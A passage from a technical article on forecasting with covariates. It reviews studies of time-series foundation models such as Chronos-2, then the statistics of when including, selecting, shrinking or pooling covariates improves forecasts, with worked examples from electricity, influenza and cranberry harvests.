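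In both tasks, the covariates plausibly affect the target and add information that its past values cannot provide. For Rossmann they were planned promotions, holidays and opening days. For the German prices they were the grid operator's day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand and of solar and wind generation. Power is cheaper on windy days, and tomorrow's wind is hard to predict from yesterday's prices. A trader could have used these forecasts at the time, so hindsight does not inflate the gain.

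Covariates had much less effect on forecasts of weekly and monthly sales in M5, a Walmart dataset. Adding eight covariates, including prices and calendar events, changed the error by less than 2% in either direction. One reason may be that a one-day event affects only a small part of a month's sales.

Meyer and colleagues also tested whether the gain on German prices depended on the covariates' timing. If t0-alpha used the wind forecast for Tuesday noon to predict Tuesday noon's price, moving the wind forecasts to the wrong hours should increase the error. They shifted both covariates by up to 64 hours in either direction and left the price history unchanged. The error grew steadily with the shift and had roughly doubled at 16 hours. Correctly timed covariates had halved the error, so a 16-hour shift removed nearly all of their benefit.

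In a second version of the test, Meyer and colleagues put the hours of each covariate in random order. The shuffled covariates did worse than the originals but still better than no covariates, even though a shuffled series contains no information about any particular hour. The researchers suggest that the shuffled values still show the general level of demand and generation. Part of the 51% may not come from hour-by-hour information, although the shift test shows that most of it depends on correct timing.

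### Solar panels and electricity demand

*Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely where a covariate helps. The study forecasts the load on 200 German low-voltage feeders, the cables that link a neighborhood's buildings to the grid. Each feeder served 36 homes on average. Many of the buildings have solar panels, so the load falls when the sun shines, and on some feeders it becomes negative because the neighborhood sends power back to the grid.

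The team ran three foundation models with and without covariates, mainly weather data. The models forecast four days ahead in 15-minute steps, over the year from April 2024. Each figure is the average forecast error in kilowatts for the median feeder.

| Model | Without covariates | With covariates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 4.81 | 3.84 | −20% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 5.12 | 4.11 | −20% |
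| TabPFN-TS | 5.00 | 4.14 | −17% |

The gain is about twice as large as on fev-bench. Around noon on each of the four days, Chronos-2's errors were clearly larger without covariates, while at night the two versions looked much the same. Covariates also helped far more with peaks in the power that feeders sent back than with peaks in consumption. Kaas and colleagues measured peak prediction with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted peaks that were real with the share of real peaks that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. Covariates raised Chronos-2's score from 0.57 to 0.78 for power sent back, but only from 0.72 to 0.75 for consumption. Last week's readings already show the habits that drive consumption, but the power sent back depends on cloud cover, which is hard to predict from those readings.

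Covariates also mattered more than the choice of model in this study, unlike in Delft. An XGBoost model that used lags, weather and details of each feeder had an average error of 4.18 kW, compared with 4.81 kW for Chronos-2 without covariates.

The 20% gain is probably larger than forecasters would get in everyday use. Even for the fourth day, the study used weather forecasts made only one to three hours ahead, which nobody issuing a four-day forecast would have had. Kaas and colleagues also removed all the covariates at once, so their results don't separate the effect of sunshine from that of temperature or holidays, although the gains at noon point to sunshine.

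### Leading indicators that models fail to use

Some of the models in these studies perform badly on much simpler tests. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, built a set of such tests called SimpleTimeBench. In one, the covariate is a copy of the target that runs 48 steps ahead, and the task is to forecast the target's next 48 steps. A model can forecast perfectly by copying the covariate's latest 48 values.

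Chronos-2 gained almost nothing from this covariate. In a random walk, each value equals the last plus a random step, so the best forecast from the series' own past repeats the last value. Adding the covariate lowered Chronos-2's error on random walks only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of that simple forecast, although an error close to zero was possible. The failure was specific to past-only covariates. When given the target's future values as a known-future covariate, Chronos-2 reproduced them almost perfectly.

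Moirai and Toto, the two other foundation models in the test, did worse still. Adding an unrelated random walk as a covariate raised Moirai's error from 1.07 to 4.75 times that of the simple forecast, and Toto's from 1.09 to 4.63 times. The copy that ran ahead raised both errors to about 5 times. An unrelated covariate left Chronos-2's error unchanged.

On a series that moves in steps, an unrelated covariate raised the error of both Moirai and Toto from 1.04 to 2.07. Two models with different designs would not normally fail by the same amount, so the way the test was run or scored may have contributed. The finding that unrelated covariates can do serious harm therefore needs confirmation from other tests. The finding that Chronos-2 ignores long leads does not depend on these figures.

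Ghoroghchian and colleagues also used real data from two gauges about 100 miles apart on the Delaware River, where a rise upstream reaches the downstream gauge roughly 14 hours later. They forecast the downstream flow 14 hours ahead with Chronos-2 and with DLinear, a linear model with 840 coefficients that they fitted to the river's own data. Adding the upstream readings lowered DLinear's average error by 24% and Chronos-2's by 6%.

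Adding the covariate brought DLinear almost level with Chronos-2, which had been much better without it. Their average errors, divided by that of a simple forecast, were 6.69 for DLinear and 6.74 for Chronos-2. But DLinear's MSFE was 25% lower, which suggests that it avoided the largest errors. In the researchers' plots, DLinear followed sudden surges in the river closely, while Chronos-2's forecasts of them were late and too low, so an operator worried about floods would prefer DLinear.

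### Are the covariates or the models at fault?

A covariate can fail to improve a forecast because it contains no new information or because the model doesn't use that information. We can't tell which from a benchmark score. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by generating data in which they knew exactly how much the covariate could contribute. They also fitted simple statistical models to the same data as a check.

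In one experiment, the target was a copy of random noise that had appeared in the covariate eight steps earlier. The target's own past was useless for prediction, and forecasts based on it missed by about 0.80 on average. A sparse linear regression, which keeps only the few predictors that matter, used the covariate's history to cut the average error to 0.001. Chronos-2 also improved a great deal. TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, t0 and CITRAS-FM also accept covariates, but their errors stayed close to 0.80, even though the signal was simple enough for a linear regression to find.

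Chronos-2's success here seems to contradict its failure on SimpleTimeBench. The lead was much shorter here, 8 or 16 steps instead of 48, which may explain the difference. In another of Choi and colleagues' experiments, a brief spike or dip in the covariate signaled a change in the target. Chronos-2 responded less as the delay between the two grew, while a simple regression fitted to the same history kept responding.

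*Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (Berthelier, Baranova et al., 2026) found a similar gap with known-future covariates. The researchers used a fixed formula to construct a target from three real series (traffic, electricity use and solar power), then gave the models all three series, including their future values. With eight weeks of history and a two-week horizon, adding the covariates cut TabPFN-TS's squared error from 0.2375 to 0.0008 but slightly raised Chronos-2's, from 0.188 to 0.194. Chronos-2 can copy one covariate, but it failed to combine three. As the researchers made the target depend more on its own last value, Chronos-2 increasingly outperformed TabPFN-TS. Each model did better on the kind of problem it was trained on.

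Training data are a likely cause. *CITRAS-FM* (2026) reports that large training collections with rich covariates are scarce, and it uses artificial covariates to supplement them. In t0-alpha's real training data, past covariates make up about a sixth of the values, and most series have no companions. Extra training helps somewhat. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on series with leading covariates, its error relative to the simple forecast fell by about 24% on the median test. On random walks, this relative error fell from 1.02 to 0.77, which is still far from zero. Training on all their test patterns at once gave gains of less than 2%, and they suspect that the model's design limits it.

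Covariates can also fail to help because they are uninformative. Many in real datasets carry little new information, such as the M5 prices at a monthly scale, and a model that uses them can do worse. Choi and colleagues added irrelevant series next to one informative covariate. TiRex-2's error rose with the first irrelevant series, and the errors of Chronos-2 and t0 rose once there were more. TimesFM-3's error hardly changed, so the harm is avoidable. Simple models can be harmed too. With the largest number of irrelevant series, the sparse regression's error rose more than any foundation model's.

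This evidence suggests that when a covariate changes well before the target but the models gain nothing from it, the models are mainly at fault. The gains on fev-bench therefore probably understate what covariates could offer, especially past-only ones. The weaknesses of foundation models cannot explain every covariate's failure, however, because the German wastewater study did not use any.

A forecaster can run the same check as Choi and colleagues by fitting a small regression with lags of both the target and the covariate. If adding the covariate improves the regression but not the foundation model, the covariate contains information that the foundation model isn't using. In that case, she may do best with the regression or with the foundation model and no covariate, whichever has the lower error on new data.

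### Planned actions and new events

Price cuts raise a further problem because a shop controls its prices. It may want to forecast sales with and without a cut and treat the difference as the cut's effect. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, simulated data in which a hidden factor influenced both the controlled variable and the outcome. For example, the weather affects demand for ice cream, and a shop might also set its prices by the weather.

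The true effect of the controlled variable was 1 in every simulation. Chronos-2's estimate was on average 0.77 higher when the hidden factor influenced the historical data than when the control had varied at random. All four models that Bai tested with covariates made this kind of error. The error does not harm an ordinary forecast as long as the shop keeps setting prices as before, but it can badly mislead a shop that is deciding whether to change them.

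Unprecedented events are even harder to forecast. *CovNovBench* (2026) tests six foundation models on cases in which the covariate does something new, such as the start of a medical treatment. None of the models was consistently accurate, and many of their average scores for predicting the direction of change were close to chance. Likewise, the regression with autoregressive errors in the promotion example could forecast 150 units only because it already had the right coefficient for a promotion. A shop that has never run a promotion has no sales from which to estimate the coefficient.

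## How strong a covariate must be to repay the cost of estimating it

A shop that has run one promotion can estimate its effect only roughly. Suppose daily sales vary independently around a known level of 100 units, with a variance of 36. The shop estimates the effect as that day's sales minus 100, which equals the true effect plus that day's shock. If promotions add 50 units, an estimate that is off by about 6 units is well worth having.

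If promotions add only 4 units, the shop will forecast the second promotion better by ignoring the effect. That forecast has an expected squared error of 36 + 4² = 52, where 36 comes from the day's own shock and 16 from the missing effect. A forecast that uses the estimated effect has an expected squared error of 36 + 36 = 72, because the estimate includes the first promotion's shock. After n promotions, the error in the estimate adds only 36/n, so using the estimate becomes better after the third promotion, when it adds 12 compared with 16 for ignoring the effect.

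### The break-even point for one covariate

The same reasoning applies to any covariate in an ARX model. In the earlier model, yₜ₊₁ equals φyₜ + βxₜ plus a shock with variance σ². Let v be the variance of the part of x that the lags of y don't predict.

Omitting x adds β²v to the expected squared forecast error, because the AR model misses β times the unpredicted part of x every period. Including x means estimating β, and least squares on T observations gives an estimate with a variance of about σ²/(Tv). The forecast multiplies the error in this estimate by the unpredicted part of x, so estimating β adds about σ²/(Tv) × v = σ²/T to the expected squared error. The v cancels because the coefficient of a covariate that hardly varies is hard to estimate, but errors in it have little effect on the forecast. Both models also have to estimate c and φ, which makes almost no difference to the comparison.

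Adding the covariate therefore lowers the MSFE when β²v > σ²/T, or

Tβ²v/σ² > 1

The square root of the left-hand side is the covariate's non-centrality, ψ, which is its true effect measured in standard errors of its estimated coefficient. Including a covariate reduces expected forecast error only if its true effect is larger than one standard error.

With σ² = v = 1 and 100 observations, the standard error is 0.1. A covariate with β = 0.2 has ψ = 2. Omitting it adds 0.04 to the MSFE and including it adds 0.01, so including it lowers the MSFE by about 3%. A covariate with β = 0.05 has ψ = 0.5. Omitting it adds 0.0025 and including it adds 0.01, so including it raises the MSFE by about 0.7%. It needs more than 400 observations before it helps, and even with unlimited data it would lower the MSFE by no more than 0.25%.

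For a rare event such as a promotion, Tv is roughly the number of times the event has happened, so the shop had to count promotions, not days. Ten years of daily sales with only two promotions contain very little information about promotions. A persistent covariate also needs more data to break even, because past y explains more of its variance. In the earlier table, the unexplained variance of x fell from 1.00 for the least persistent covariate to 0.25 for the most persistent, so the most persistent one needs four times as much data.

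Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, consider two covariates, one of which is certain to stay in the model. If the forecaster knows next period's values of both, the MSFE is σ²(1 + 3/T) with the second covariate and σ²(1 + ψ²/T)(1 + 2/T) without it. The two MSFEs are equal at ψ² = T/(T + 2), which is 0.96 for 50 observations and approaches 1 as the sample grows. The correlation between the covariates doesn't change this threshold, although it makes any given β harder to estimate.

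### Twenty useless covariates

A single bad covariate does little harm, since the most it can cost is about σ²/T. The trouble comes from adding many. For k normally distributed covariates with no effect on the target, the exact MSFE is σ² multiplied by

1 + k/(T − k − 1)

The table shows the resulting increase.

| Useless covariates (k) | 50 observations | 100 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
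| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 69% | 25% | 4% |
| 40 | 444% | 68% | 9% |

With 100 observations, adding 20 useless covariates raises the MSFE by a quarter. The simple rule of 1% per covariate would give 20%. The rest arises because covariates that are uncorrelated in the population are still correlated by chance in a short sample, which makes every coefficient estimate less precise. An AR model with lags doesn't meet the formula's assumptions exactly, but the result is much the same.

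The same twenty covariates would lower the average squared error in the fitting data by about 20%. The forecaster would therefore see nothing wrong there, even though the model would forecast a quarter worse than one with no covariates.

Including covariates can worsen forecasts even when they have real effects. If each of the twenty had β = 0.1, leaving them all out would raise the MSFE by 20%, and including them would raise it by 25%.

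### Real effects that make forecasts worse

The covariate with β = 0.05 Granger-causes y, since using it improves the best possible forecast by 0.25%. But estimation noise, which Granger's definition leaves out, makes the fitted ARX model forecast worse than the fitted AR model until the sample size passes 400.

Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, use the example of forecasting investment from its own past and an interest rate. If the interest rate's coefficients are small but not zero, the model that includes it is the true one, but a forecaster may still do better to leave it out. They point out that most empirical work on Granger causality tests whether coefficients are zero, and so never checks whether adding the second series makes the forecast worse.

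They also show the effect without any covariate. They generated data from a model with one lag of y and one lag of the shock, then forecast the next value using both the correct model form and a plain AR(1), with estimated coefficients. Over a sizable range of true coefficients, the AR(1) forecast better, although it was the wrong model. This range shrank when the sample grew from 50 to 100 observations. Similarly, in Clark and McCracken's simulations, inflation depended on the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output), but a simple AR model often forecast inflation as well as a model that included the gap, or better.

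### Deciding whether to keep a covariate

The forecaster doesn't know ψ and must estimate it with the t-statistic, t, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. On average, t² overstates ψ² by about 1, because the noise in t has a variance of about 1. So t² averages about 1 for a useless covariate and about 2 for one at the break-even point.

The Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, uses this same cutoff. It selects the regression with the lowest value of T ln(RSS/T) + 2k, where k is the number of coefficients and RSS is the sum of squared errors on the fitting data. An extra covariate lowers the first term by about t² and raises the second by 2, so it stays if t² exceeds 2. This is equivalent to a significance test at the 16% level, whereas the usual 5% level requires t² above 3.84. The Bayesian information criterion requires t²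 above ln T, or 4.6 with 100 observations. In Costantini and Kunst's summary of the theory for large samples, the Akaike criterion gives the best predictions. The Bayesian criterion finds the correct model if it is among the candidates, but its forecast errors are slightly larger.

Another line of work reaches a stricter rule from the same starting point. Trenkler and Toutenburg proved in 1992 that two nested regressions forecast equally well when the non-centrality of the usual F-test equals 1. Their proof requires strictly exogenous covariates and errors that are normal, independent and of constant variance. An AR model breaks the first condition because its lags depend on past shocks. In *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, Clark and McCracken (2009) derived a large-sample version that permits lags and turned it into a test. It tests whether the coefficient is large enough to make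 the ARX model more accurate, rather than whether it differs from zero, which raises the 10% cutoff for t² from 2.706 to 5.217. The Clark–West test allows for the same estimation noise when forecasts are compared out of sample.

The difference matters when the gain from the covariates is close to the error added by estimating their coefficients. Clark and McCracken simulated stock returns for which adding the covariates neither helped nor hurt the forecasts. At a one-month horizon, the covariates were still significant in 22% to 38% of samples under the usual test, compared with 8% to 9% under the new test.

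They then tested 16 published predictors of monthly US stock returns, using data from 1956 to 2002. At the one-month horizon, seven were significant by the usual test and none by the new one. At 12 months, only the return on long-term bonds passed. The comparison model was a constant rather than an autoregression, but the arithmetic is the same. For net equity issuance, the amount of new stock that companies sell, the break-even coefficient is 0.187 with 360 months of data, or about 0.15 with the 564 months in the sample. The estimate was 0.23, or roughly 1.5 standard errors, so t² is about 2.4. A forecaster using the Akaike criterion would keep this predictor, and one using the new test would drop it.

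### Which cutoff forecasts best

The rules give different answers because they put different weights on including a useless covariate and leaving out a useful one. The stricter test keeps the AR model unless the evidence against it is strong, which guards against useless covariates but also excludes many useful ones. Clark and McCracken simulated a covariate whose true effect was about twice the break-even size. In samples of 600 months, their test detected it 37% of the time, compared with 73% for the usual test.

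The table gives the expected excess squared forecast error of each rule, as a percentage of the noise variance, for one covariate with σ² = v = 1 and 100 observations. The values are calculated from the normal distribution.

| True β | Always omit | Always include | Keep if t² > 2 | Keep if t² > 3.84 | Keep if t² > 5.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
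| 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 16.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

When there is a reasonable case that a single covariate matters, including it is better than testing it first. At β = 0.1, where including the covariate and excluding it give equally accurate forecasts, every testing rule does worse than both. A weak covariate tends to pass the test in samples where chance has made its estimated coefficient too large, so the forecaster keeps it when the estimate is least accurate.

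Castle and colleagues' formula for the MSFE after selection leaves out the inflation of estimates that pass the test. It averages the MSFEs of the models with and without the covariate, weighted by the chance of passing. By this formula, a useless covariate tested at the 16% level raises the MSFE by only 0.16 of the amount it would if always included. Allowing for the inflated estimates raises this fraction to 0.57.

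Selection is worthwhile when most of the candidates are useless. Suppose a forecaster has 19 useless covariates and one with β = 0.4. Omitting all of them raises mean squared forecast error by 16%, and including all of them raises it by 25%. The increase is about 12% if the forecaster keeps those with t² above 2, 6.5% with the 5% test, and 4.5% with the strictest cutoff. If most of the twenty had real effects, the order would reverse. The right cutoff therefore depends on how many of the candidates the forecaster expects to matter, which can't be inferred from any one candidate's t-statistic.

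Simulations by Castle and colleagues in the 2021 version of *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* support this. They compare an AR(1) model with models whose covariates are chosen by Autometrics, a program that searches through combinations of predictors and keeps those significant at a set level. These figures are MSFEs relative to the AR(1) model, for three sets of simulations that differed in the strength of the relevant covariates. The forecaster knew the covariates' future values, and nothing in the system shifted.

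| Model | Weak covariates | Mixed | Strong covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Selection at the 1% level | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Selection at the 16% level | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| All candidates | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.08 |

The model with every candidate covariate forecast worse than the AR(1) model even when the relevant covariates were strong. Multiplying the bottom row by the AR(1) model's own MSFE gives about 1.54 in all three columns. The noise variance is 1, so estimating the full model's coefficients added about 0.54 to its MSFE whether or not the covariates mattered.

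Forecasts were also worse at the 16% significance level than at the 1% level every time. Castle and colleagues still recommend 10% to 16% as a precaution for a forecaster who doesn't know what kind of data she has, because in the rest of their simulations, where the means of some covariates shifted, dropping a relevant covariate led to very poor forecasts. They add that keeping an irrelevant covariate whose mean shifts can also worsen forecasts.

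They say that having to select the covariates adds little to the forecast error. That holds when the forecaster doesn't know the covariates' future values, because the errors from guessing those values far outweigh the errors from selection, but it doesn't hold when the future values are known. In the 2018 simulations with eight relevant covariates out of 15 and known future values, a model containing exactly the relevant covariates had a mean squared forecast error of 1.13, compared with 1.38 for selection at the 5% level. When each covariate's past average replaced its future value, the errors were 1.59 for the model with the relevant covariates and 1.63 for selection.

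### Using part of the estimate

Keeping or dropping a covariate is an all-or-nothing choice, and a forecaster can do better by using only part of the estimated coefficient. Suppose she multiplies it by a number s between 0 and 1. The part of the effect that she gives up costs (1 − s)²β²v, and the noise that remains costs s²σ²/T. The total is smallest at

s = ψ²/(1 + ψ²)

At the break-even point, the ideal shrinkage factor s is one half, and the loss with 100 observations is 0.5%, compared with 1% for either omitting or including the covariate. At β = 0.2, the ideal s is 0.8 and the loss is 0.8%. With the ideal s, shrinkage beats both alternatives whenever the covariate has any effect.

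The ideal s depends on ψ, which is unknown, so statisticians usually shrink many coefficients by a common amount estimated from the data. A Bayesian forecaster does this by first assuming that each coefficient is probably close to zero, so that only strong evidence moves the estimate far from zero.

Averaging the AR and ARX forecasts is a form of shrinkage. If both models use the same data, the ARX forecast equals the AR forecast plus the estimated coefficient on x times the part of x that the lags don't predict. An equal average halves this last term, which is the same as setting s to one half.

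Clark and McCracken (2008), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, derived the best weights for such an average. With one covariate, the best weight on the AR model is 1/(1 + ψ²). This weight is one half when the two models are equally accurate. It falls as the sample grows, because more data make the estimate of the covariate's coefficient more reliable.

In their simulations and applications to real data, the average was very likely to beat both of the models it combined, though the gains were often modest or small. Equal weights typically did at least as well as estimated ones, and the averages compared well with Bayesian shrinkage. A plausible reason is that t² is such a poor guide to ψ² that a fixed guess of one half is often no worse. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* similarly explains that equal weights generally succeed because they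 remove the error from estimating the weights, although they introduce some bias.

With 100 observations, an equal average of the AR and ARX forecasts raises the mean squared error by (1 + ψ²)/4 percent, so it beats both models when ψ lies between about 0.6 and 1.7. For stronger covariates, the ARX model alone is better. When β = 0.4, averaging raises the error by 4.25%, compared with 1% for the ARX model. A shop whose promotions add 50 units should therefore not average in a forecast that ignores them.

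Castle and colleagues found that averaging did well in much more varied conditions. They ranked eight forecasting methods across all their experiments, including those with shifts, using a 10% selection level. An average of covariate forecasts and an AR(1) forecast of the target came first. The AR(1) forecast alone came second, ahead of every method that used only covariates.

### Borrowing data from other series

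All of these remedies keep the sample size fixed. The other way to get past the threshold is to increase T. Few forecasters can wait ten years for more data, but many have other series that behave like the one they want to forecast.

If M series share the same β and have independent shocks, fitting one model to all of them cuts the mean squared error added by estimating β from σ²/T to σ²/(MT). The covariate with β = 0.05 needed 400 observations, and four series of just over 100 each would supply them. In practice the coefficients differ somewhat between series, and a pooled model gives each series the average. Pooling still forecasts better than separate models as long as the true coefficients vary between series by less than the standard error of a coefficient estimated from one series. Short, noisy series are therefore the best candidates for pooling, because their separate estimates are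 the least precise.

The influenza model Flusion shows how much this can help. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) built it for the forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs each winter, in which teams forecast weekly influenza admissions in each state for the current week and the next three. Hospitals began reporting these figures in 2020, and COVID-19 made the first two years abnormal, so the series contained only one ordinary influenza season when the 2023/24 season began.

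Ray and colleagues had two related signals with longer histories: the rate of laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions at a selected set of hospitals, and an estimate of the share of doctors' visits made by patients with influenza. They used these signals as extra training data rather than as covariates. They put all three signals on a common scale and trained one model to forecast any of them, in any location, from that signal's own recent values and the time of year. This added training examples but almost no predictors. For example, a rise in doctors' visits in Ohio in 2015 was used as another example of how influenza develops, not as a predictor of admissions in Ohio.

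Flusion ranked first among the models in that season's challenge. Its WIS was 39% lower than that of a baseline that carries the latest value forward, while the WIS of the CDC's combination of all the teams' forecasts was 27% lower. Flusion averages the forecasts of three models. Two use gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The third is a pooled ARX model.

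Afterwards the team refitted the parts with pieces removed. The table gives the average WIS.

| Model | Training data | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Main boosting model | Three signals, all locations | 30.3 |
| Boosting, one model per location | Three signals, one location | 37.8 |
| ARX | Admissions only, all locations | 39.5 |
| Boosting, admissions only | Admissions only, all locations | 41.5 |
| Baseline | – | 48.5 |

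The extra signals lowered the main boosting model's WIS by 27%, and pooling locations lowered it by 20%. Removing either one also made its forecasts far too confident. The 50% intervals contained the outcome 53% of the time for the full model, 36% without the extra signals and 33% without the other locations. Because the states' seasons rise and fall together, the 1,500 observations of admissions from 50 states over 30 weeks amounted to something closer to one example of a whole season. Other signals from earlier years gave the model more examples.

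The results of the two models trained on admissions alone also fit the argument about estimation error. The boosting model, with 114 predictors, did slightly worse than the ARX model, with 24 coefficients, and overtook it only when given more data. The boosting model also skipped the summer weeks, so the number of predictors may not explain the whole difference.

The ARX component combined several of the remedies. It used eight lags of admissions and one covariate, which was 3 in Christmas week, 2 one week before or after, 1 two weeks before or after, and 0 otherwise. All locations shared the same coefficients, and a Bayesian prior pulled them toward zero. Ray and colleagues judged that one season of data from one state would not have been enough to estimate the 24 coefficients. Eight of them served only to forecast the Christmas variable, whose future values are known from the calendar,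 and the team planned to remove that step.

Here too, averaging the main boosting model with the ARX model helped a little, lowering the WIS from 30.3 to 29.9, although the ARX model was much weaker. Adding the second boosting model, which lacked the predictors for a signal's recent level, raised the WIS to 30.2.

These experiments are strong evidence for pooling, though they cover only one season in one country. They provide much weaker evidence about covariates. No version of Flusion used the current value of one signal to forecast another, so the results can't show whether doctors' visits would have improved the forecasts of admissions. The team also didn't test the ARX model without its Christmas variable. Ray and colleagues expect that using the signals' current values would help. They avoided it partly because the three signals arrive with different delays and are revised differently.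 Those differences matter much less for a past season used as training data.

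## Covariates that are noisy or must themselves be forecast

The break-even calculation assumed that the forecaster knows the covariate's value exactly. That is true of holidays, but tomorrow's temperature is only a forecast, and a wastewater reading is a rough measure of how many people are infected. Errors in the covariate pass into the forecast of the target, so even a covariate with a strong and well-estimated effect can make that forecast worse.

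### Ashley's criterion

Take the model in which y responds to x at once:

yₜ₊₁ = φyₜ + βxₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₁

As before, β = 0.5, and x and the noise ε each have variance 1. Suppose also that x has a mean of zero and takes a new random value every period, so past values of y don't help predict the next x. The forecaster knows φ and β but has only a forecast of xₜ₊₁, written x̂.

If she leaves x out, she in effect assumes that it will equal its mean. Her error is βxₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₁, and her MSFE is 1 + β²Var(x) = 1.25. If she puts x̂ into the equation, her error is β(xₜ₊₁ − x̂) + εₜ₊₁. As long as the errors in x̂ are unrelated to ε, her MSFE is 1 + β²MSE(x̂), where MSE(x̂) is the mean squared error of the covariate forecast. Including the covariate therefore hurts when

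MSE(x̂) > Var(x)

A covariate forecast with a squared error of 0.5 gives an MSFE of 1.125, which is better than leaving x out. A squared error of 1.5 gives 1.375, which is 10% worse than leaving x out. The threshold doesn't depend on β, so a covariate with a large effect needs as accurate a forecast as one with a small effect.

The economist Richard Ashley published this criterion in 1983, in a paper on whether macroeconomic forecasts are useful as inputs to other forecasts. Common methods of forecasting a covariate can fail it, even though always predicting the mean of x gives a squared error equal to the variance. For example, repeating the last value of x gives a squared error of 2(1 − ρ) times the variance, where ρ is the correlation between consecutive values of x. This exceeds the variance whenever ρ is below 0.5.

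A covariate forecast that passes Ashley's test can still make the forecast of y worse, because estimating β adds error and because past values of y may already predict x fairly well. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.9, past y predicts x with a squared error of 0.63. A covariate forecast with a squared error of 0.8 would pass the test but give an MSFE of 1.20, compared with 1.16 from past y alone. Allen, in *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* (1984), reports that in Ashley's own trials the benefit was always doubtful once MSE(x̂)/Var(x) exceeded about 0.7.

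Allen's example is the Massachusetts cranberry harvest, which the growers' cooperative Ocean Spray needed to forecast in order to decide how many storage bins to lease. The basic model used a time trend and two indicators for farming methods (sprinklers and wet harvesting), all known in advance. Allen then added the February temperature, first as measured and then as forecast. The errors are for the 48 harvests from 1932 to 1979.

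| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| ARIMA on past yields | 97.1 |
| Trend and farming methods | 57.3 |
| The same, with the actual February temperature | 49.9 |
| The same, with a forecast of the February temperature | 60.5 |

Knowing the February temperature lowered the error by 13%, but using a forecast of it raised the error by 6%. The temperature forecast had passed Ashley's test with a ratio of 0.91. The temperature forecasts in the table are for only one month ahead, so a grower forecasting in December would have had a worse forecast of the February temperature. Allen concluded that it was best to start with the trend and the farming methods, and to add each month's temperature only after it had been measured. The errors are measured on the data Allen used to fit the models, but he reports that forecasts for 1980 to 1983 agreed with them.

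The ratio is estimated from a limited number of past forecasts. In *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts*, Lin, Chou and Chou (2011) developed three formal tests of the ratio and applied them to six macroeconomic forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

### Two ways to avoid the problem

Allen estimated the coefficient on temperature from actual temperatures, then applied it to forecast temperatures. A reviewer suggested estimating it from past temperature forecasts instead. Allen thought this would probably give the same result as screening out the bad forecasts, but the reviewer's method can do better because it lets the model give a poor forecast partial weight.

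Suppose x̂ equals the true x plus an independent error u. A regression of y on x̂ gives a coefficient of

β × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

If u has a variance of 1.5, the coefficient is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the model puts less weight on the imperfect covariate forecast. The table gives the resulting MSFE for different error variances.

| Variance of the error in x̂ | Leave x out | Coefficient from actual x | Coefficient from past x̂ |
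|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.083 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 1.15 |

The forecast of x with a squared error of 1.5 fails Ashley's test badly, but it still lowers the MSFE from 1.25 to 1.15 when the coefficient is estimated from past forecasts. Apart from estimation noise, the MSFE in the last column can never be higher than the MSFE without x.

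A well-made forecast of x doesn't need this correction. It stays close to the mean when there is little information, so it varies less than x. Its squared error can't exceed the variance of x, and a regression on it gives the full β. Ashley's criterion therefore identifies forecasts that vary too much.

The drawback is that the forecaster needs an archive of past covariate forecasts, all made equally far ahead. Such an archive is often shorter than the record of actual values, which makes β harder to estimate.

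She can also do without covariate forecasts and regress yₜ₊₁ on yₜ and the latest measured value, xₜ. *Forecasting with regression* points out that all the predictors are then available when she makes the forecast. If x follows an autoregression with coefficient ρ, the coefficient on xₜ becomes βρ, and the forecast is as good as one that uses the best forecast of x from its own past. As in the earlier table, this doesn't help when x takes a new random value every period. It also leaves out what outside experts know about the future of x, which for weather is a lot.

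*Leveraging Exogenous Regressors in Demand Forecasting*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Microsoft and Copenhagen Business School, includes an example that forecasts rides on Chicago's bike-sharing service for 4,447 combinations of station and hour. ARIMA forecasts alone were off by 1.112 rides on average. Adding five covariates without information on their future values raised the average error to 1.749. When a neural network forecast the covariates first, the average error fell to 1.10.

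Forecasting the covariates avoided nearly all the harm but produced a gain of only about 1%. The five covariates were rail boardings, three weather measures, and the number of holidays, which needs no forecasting. In the study's simulations, even models with perfectly known covariates sometimes failed to beat ARIMA.

### Noise in the measurements

The figures in the table also apply to a noisy measurement of x because, like the covariate forecast, it is the true value plus an independent error. Economists call the shrinking of the coefficient attenuation bias. *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) contrasts errors that add noise in this way with errors that remove signal.

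The smaller coefficient is the right one for forecasting, as with the distorted coefficients in the earlier example, but the covariate improves the forecast less. If the noise has the same variance as x, including the covariate lowers the MSFE by 0.125 instead of 0.25, and roughly twice as many observations are needed for that gain to outweigh the error from estimating the coefficient.

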